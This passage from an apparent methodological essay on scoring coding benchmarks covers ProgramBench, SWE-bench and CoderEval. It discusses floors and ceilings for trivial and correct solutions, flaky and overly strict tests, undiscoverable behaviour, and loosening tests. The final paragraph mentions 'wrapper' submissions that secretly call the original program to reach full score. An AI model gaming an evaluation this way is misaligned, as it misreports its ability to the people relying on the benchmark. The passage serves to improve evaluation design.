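Proportional credit is a poor choice for tasks with only two possible answers because it rewards guessing. Suppose we treat the 93 refusal tests in the shader example as trivial and the 7 valid shaders as hard. A driver that refuses everything then scores 0, but one that flips a coin scores 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.93 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.27. Under Youden's J, the coin-flipper would also score 0.

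Zarov and colleagues list all of these fixes for trivial credit but do not compare models trained with and without them. The arithmetic shows that the fixes remove credit from the policies they target, but how much they improve a model's learning remains untested.

### When a correct solution scores below the maximum

Correcting a score requires a ceiling, the score a correct program earns, as well as a floor, the score trivial behaviour earns. In the Harbor port of ProgramBench, a "reference solution" puts the original program back after the grader has deleted it, then runs the tests. In *bencalvert04/programbench*, the port's developer, bencalvert04, expects this solution to average below 1.0 over the 200 tasks and attributes this to partial branch coverage and flaky tests, which sometimes fail on a correct program. The documentation describes the shortfall as a known property of ProgramBench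 but does not give its size.

Occasional test failures by a correct program barely affect its pass rate but can greatly lower an all-or-nothing score. Suppose a task has 770 tests, the median for ProgramBench, and a correct program independently passes each one 99.9% of the time. Its average pass rate is 99.9%, but it passes all 770 tests in only about 46% of runs. The two measures therefore need separate ceilings. The port reports the pass rate, whether every test passed and whether at least 95% passed, so running the reference solution several times would give a ceiling for each.

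Stubs pass 11.3% of the Java problems in CoderEval and the reference solutions pass 91.3%, so the floor and ceiling are both known. A model that solves 60% would have a corrected score of (60 − 11.3) / (91.3 − 11.3), or 61%. Assuming a ceiling of 100% would give 55%. A corrected score can exceed 100%, since a model may pass a test that the reference solution fails.

#### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

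A ceiling of 1 shows that the reference solution passes, but other correct solutions may still fail. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example from an audit of tests for training coding agents. A bug report said that a program's help message left out one of its flags. An automated judge added the flag to the printed message and confirmed that it appeared, but the submission scored 0. The test required an internal function to return the message as text, as it did in the original developer's fix, whereas the judge's version only printed it. This outcome comes from the judge's own report, not an independent rerun.

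For each SWE-bench task, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two language models whether a competent developer could write a correct repair that the tests would reject. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date form in the web framework Django crashed when a user entered a very large year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", a value the bug report never mentions.

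The judges are fairly reliable on clear cases. They flagged 89% of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had marked as too strict, and 4% of 94 tasks that appeared to be fine. Borderline tasks are probably harder to judge, and Aggarwal and Hu do not measure accuracy on them.

Every task in SWE-bench has a reference repair that passes its tests, so the ceiling in the formula would be close to 1 despite these faults. A lower ceiling would not be a good correction, because the faulty tests affect some agents more than others, and an agent that happens to return "0-0-0" loses no score to them.

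### Can an agent discover everything the tests check?

ProgramBench avoids one kind of strictness because the agent can run the original program. Requiring an exact output such as "0-0-0" would be fair, since the agent could enter a large year and see the result, although it would have to think of trying that input.

The critic of ProgramBench mentioned earlier argues that some tested behaviour is practically undiscoverable. An extreme example is a program with a back door, which behaves normally until a user enters one particular string. An agent that reads the documentation and experiments sensibly would never try that string. The critic thinks the sequence-analysis tool seqtk has a milder version of this problem, because the tests cover two subcommands that are missing from the documentation the agent receives.

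Yang and colleagues had addressed the general objection in the paper that introduced the benchmark, arguing that a test can't contain hidden information if the agent could run the same command on the original program. In their view, an agent that fails to try an unusual combination of flags and inputs hasn't explored thoroughly enough, and the benchmark partly measures how thoroughly an agent explores.

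They consider a function borderline impossible to find if no documentation, help message or ordinary experiment reveals it. They also acknowledge that testing such functions might encourage models to try random inputs instead of investigating systematically. They reviewed all 200 projects and found no case where supported behaviour was entirely absent from the materials the agent starts with. Their audit of the tests also found no use of an undocumented flag or subcommand.

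The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. If the critic is right about seqtk, the audit missed something, which is plausible among 248,853 tests. The critic may instead have overlooked a help message that lists the two subcommands. Anyone with the benchmark could check by comparing the subcommands in the seqtk tests with those in its documentation and help output. The audit came before the critique, so it does not directly address this example.

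The disagreement is also about what counts as telling the agent the requirements. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test instances, which it considers fair, from hidden requirements, which it considers unfair. If a public specification asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, testing it on an unseen JSON file is fair, but testing it on a YAML file is not. How this rule applies to ProgramBench depends on whether the original program is part of the specification. Yang and colleagues say it is, which would make all of its stable behaviour public. Someone who thinks the specification includes only the documentation and help text would call an undocumented subcommand a hidden requirement.

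Being able to find something in principle is a very weak standard. There are about 11.9 million possible five-letter names for a subcommand. An agent that tried 1,000 a second would get through them in 3.3 hours, well within ProgramBench's six-hour limit. It could therefore find a hidden subcommand by trying every name, but that would be almost no evidence of its ability to design software.

The original program passes even the tests of behaviour that an agent can't discover by experiment, so these tests don't lower the measured ceiling. They do lower the score that an honest agent can realistically reach. If 2 of 1,000 tests are undiscoverable, the best realistic pass rate is 0.998, which hardly matters, but the best all-or-nothing score is 0. Later models have passed every test on some tasks, so those tasks are possible, though the agents may have remembered the source code instead of discovering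 all the behaviour by experiment.

### Making strict tests more lenient

Designers could remove or loosen strict tests instead of adjusting for them, but this can let incorrect programs pass. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ran into this when improving the tests for a collection of competitive programming problems. They could check the tests against about 2.4 million human solutions, some correct and some incorrect.

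A language model wrote programs that generated new inputs, and verified human solutions supplied the expected outputs. On 257 problems from a random sample, the new tests reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. The share of supposedly correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

The second change is hard to interpret. On one problem, new tests caught 26 incorrect solutions and rejected only three that had been labelled correct. A manual check found bugs in those three, so the tests had corrected their labels. On another problem, the new inputs were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time and only 12% still passed, which made the tests too demanding to measure correctness.

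Chambon and colleagues removed new tests that too many correct solutions failed. For example, they dropped a test if more than 20% of correct solutions ran out of time on it, up to a limit per problem. This let more correct solutions pass, but on some problems it also let incorrect solutions pass again, because a test that is too slow for many correct programs may also be the only one that catches a particular bug.

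They then discarded problems where the conflict remained. A problem stayed only if it kept at least five correct solutions, lost no more than 25% of its correct solutions, and fewer than 5% of incorrect solutions passed. Together with the other filters, this reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. Chambon and colleagues warn that very strict filtering could leave mostly easy problems, whose original tests were already adequate.

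Aggarwal and Hu found the same tradeoff when they loosened tests in SWE-bench Verified. A language model edited the tests that both judges had flagged to make them accept other reasonable repairs. The edited tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original developers' repair. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the edited ones.

Some of those patches may be wrong, since loosening a test lets more patches through whether or not the original was too strict. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests on these tasks, 29% passed the loosened ones. Most of these came from five tasks. On four of the five, the few patches examined fixed the reported problem but missed a related case that the original test had covered.

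Subtracting 29% from 61% does not give the share of correct patches, because the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty and in how many patches they have. The comparison does show that the flagged tests rejected far more patches for questionable reasons. If all the newly passing patches on flagged tasks were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as upper limits.

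Designers have to measure both f and c again after any such repair. Removing a strict test may let a different correct solution reach the maximum score, but it may also raise the score of a trivial program that used to fail that test.

### Correcting, deleting or requiring every test

The table applies the methods to the two models from the earlier ranking example. The floor is 0.3. Model A passes every trivial test and 10% of the others, while model B passes half of the trivial tests and 20% of the others.

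| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected pass rate | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Linear correction | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Deleting the trivial tests | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Proportional credit | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |

Of the three remedies for partial credit, only the linear correction leaves A ahead. It is most useful when only total scores are available, as with many published leaderboards, or when the trivial credit comes from a formula, so there is no particular test to delete. It also makes scores easier to compare across tasks with different floors. When the result of every test is available, counting the non-trivial tests directly is better.

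Deleting a test, as a dummy pass gate does, makes sense when the test checks nothing of value, such as one that passes any program that exits normally. It makes less sense for tests of help text or error handling, which a complete program should pass. Proportional credit keeps those tests in the score but gives no credit to a program that does nothing else. Youden's J does the same for tasks where the only answers are "accept" and "reject".

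An all-or-nothing score suits a user who can only use a complete replacement for a program. But it gives A and B the same score, and a correct program can lose all credit because of a single flaky or undiscoverable test. It may also need correcting, since the idle agent scores 38% on τ-bench.

A benchmark can publish more than one of these measures. ProgramBench could keep the share of tasks where every test passes as its main result and add a corrected pass rate for models that complete few or no tasks.

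None of these methods can detect a wrapper, because they depend only on test results. The Harbor port measures its ceiling by running the original program, so a submission that secretly calls that program would also score c, and the linear correction would give it (c − f) / (c − f) = 1. Designers still need the defences against wrappers described earlier.
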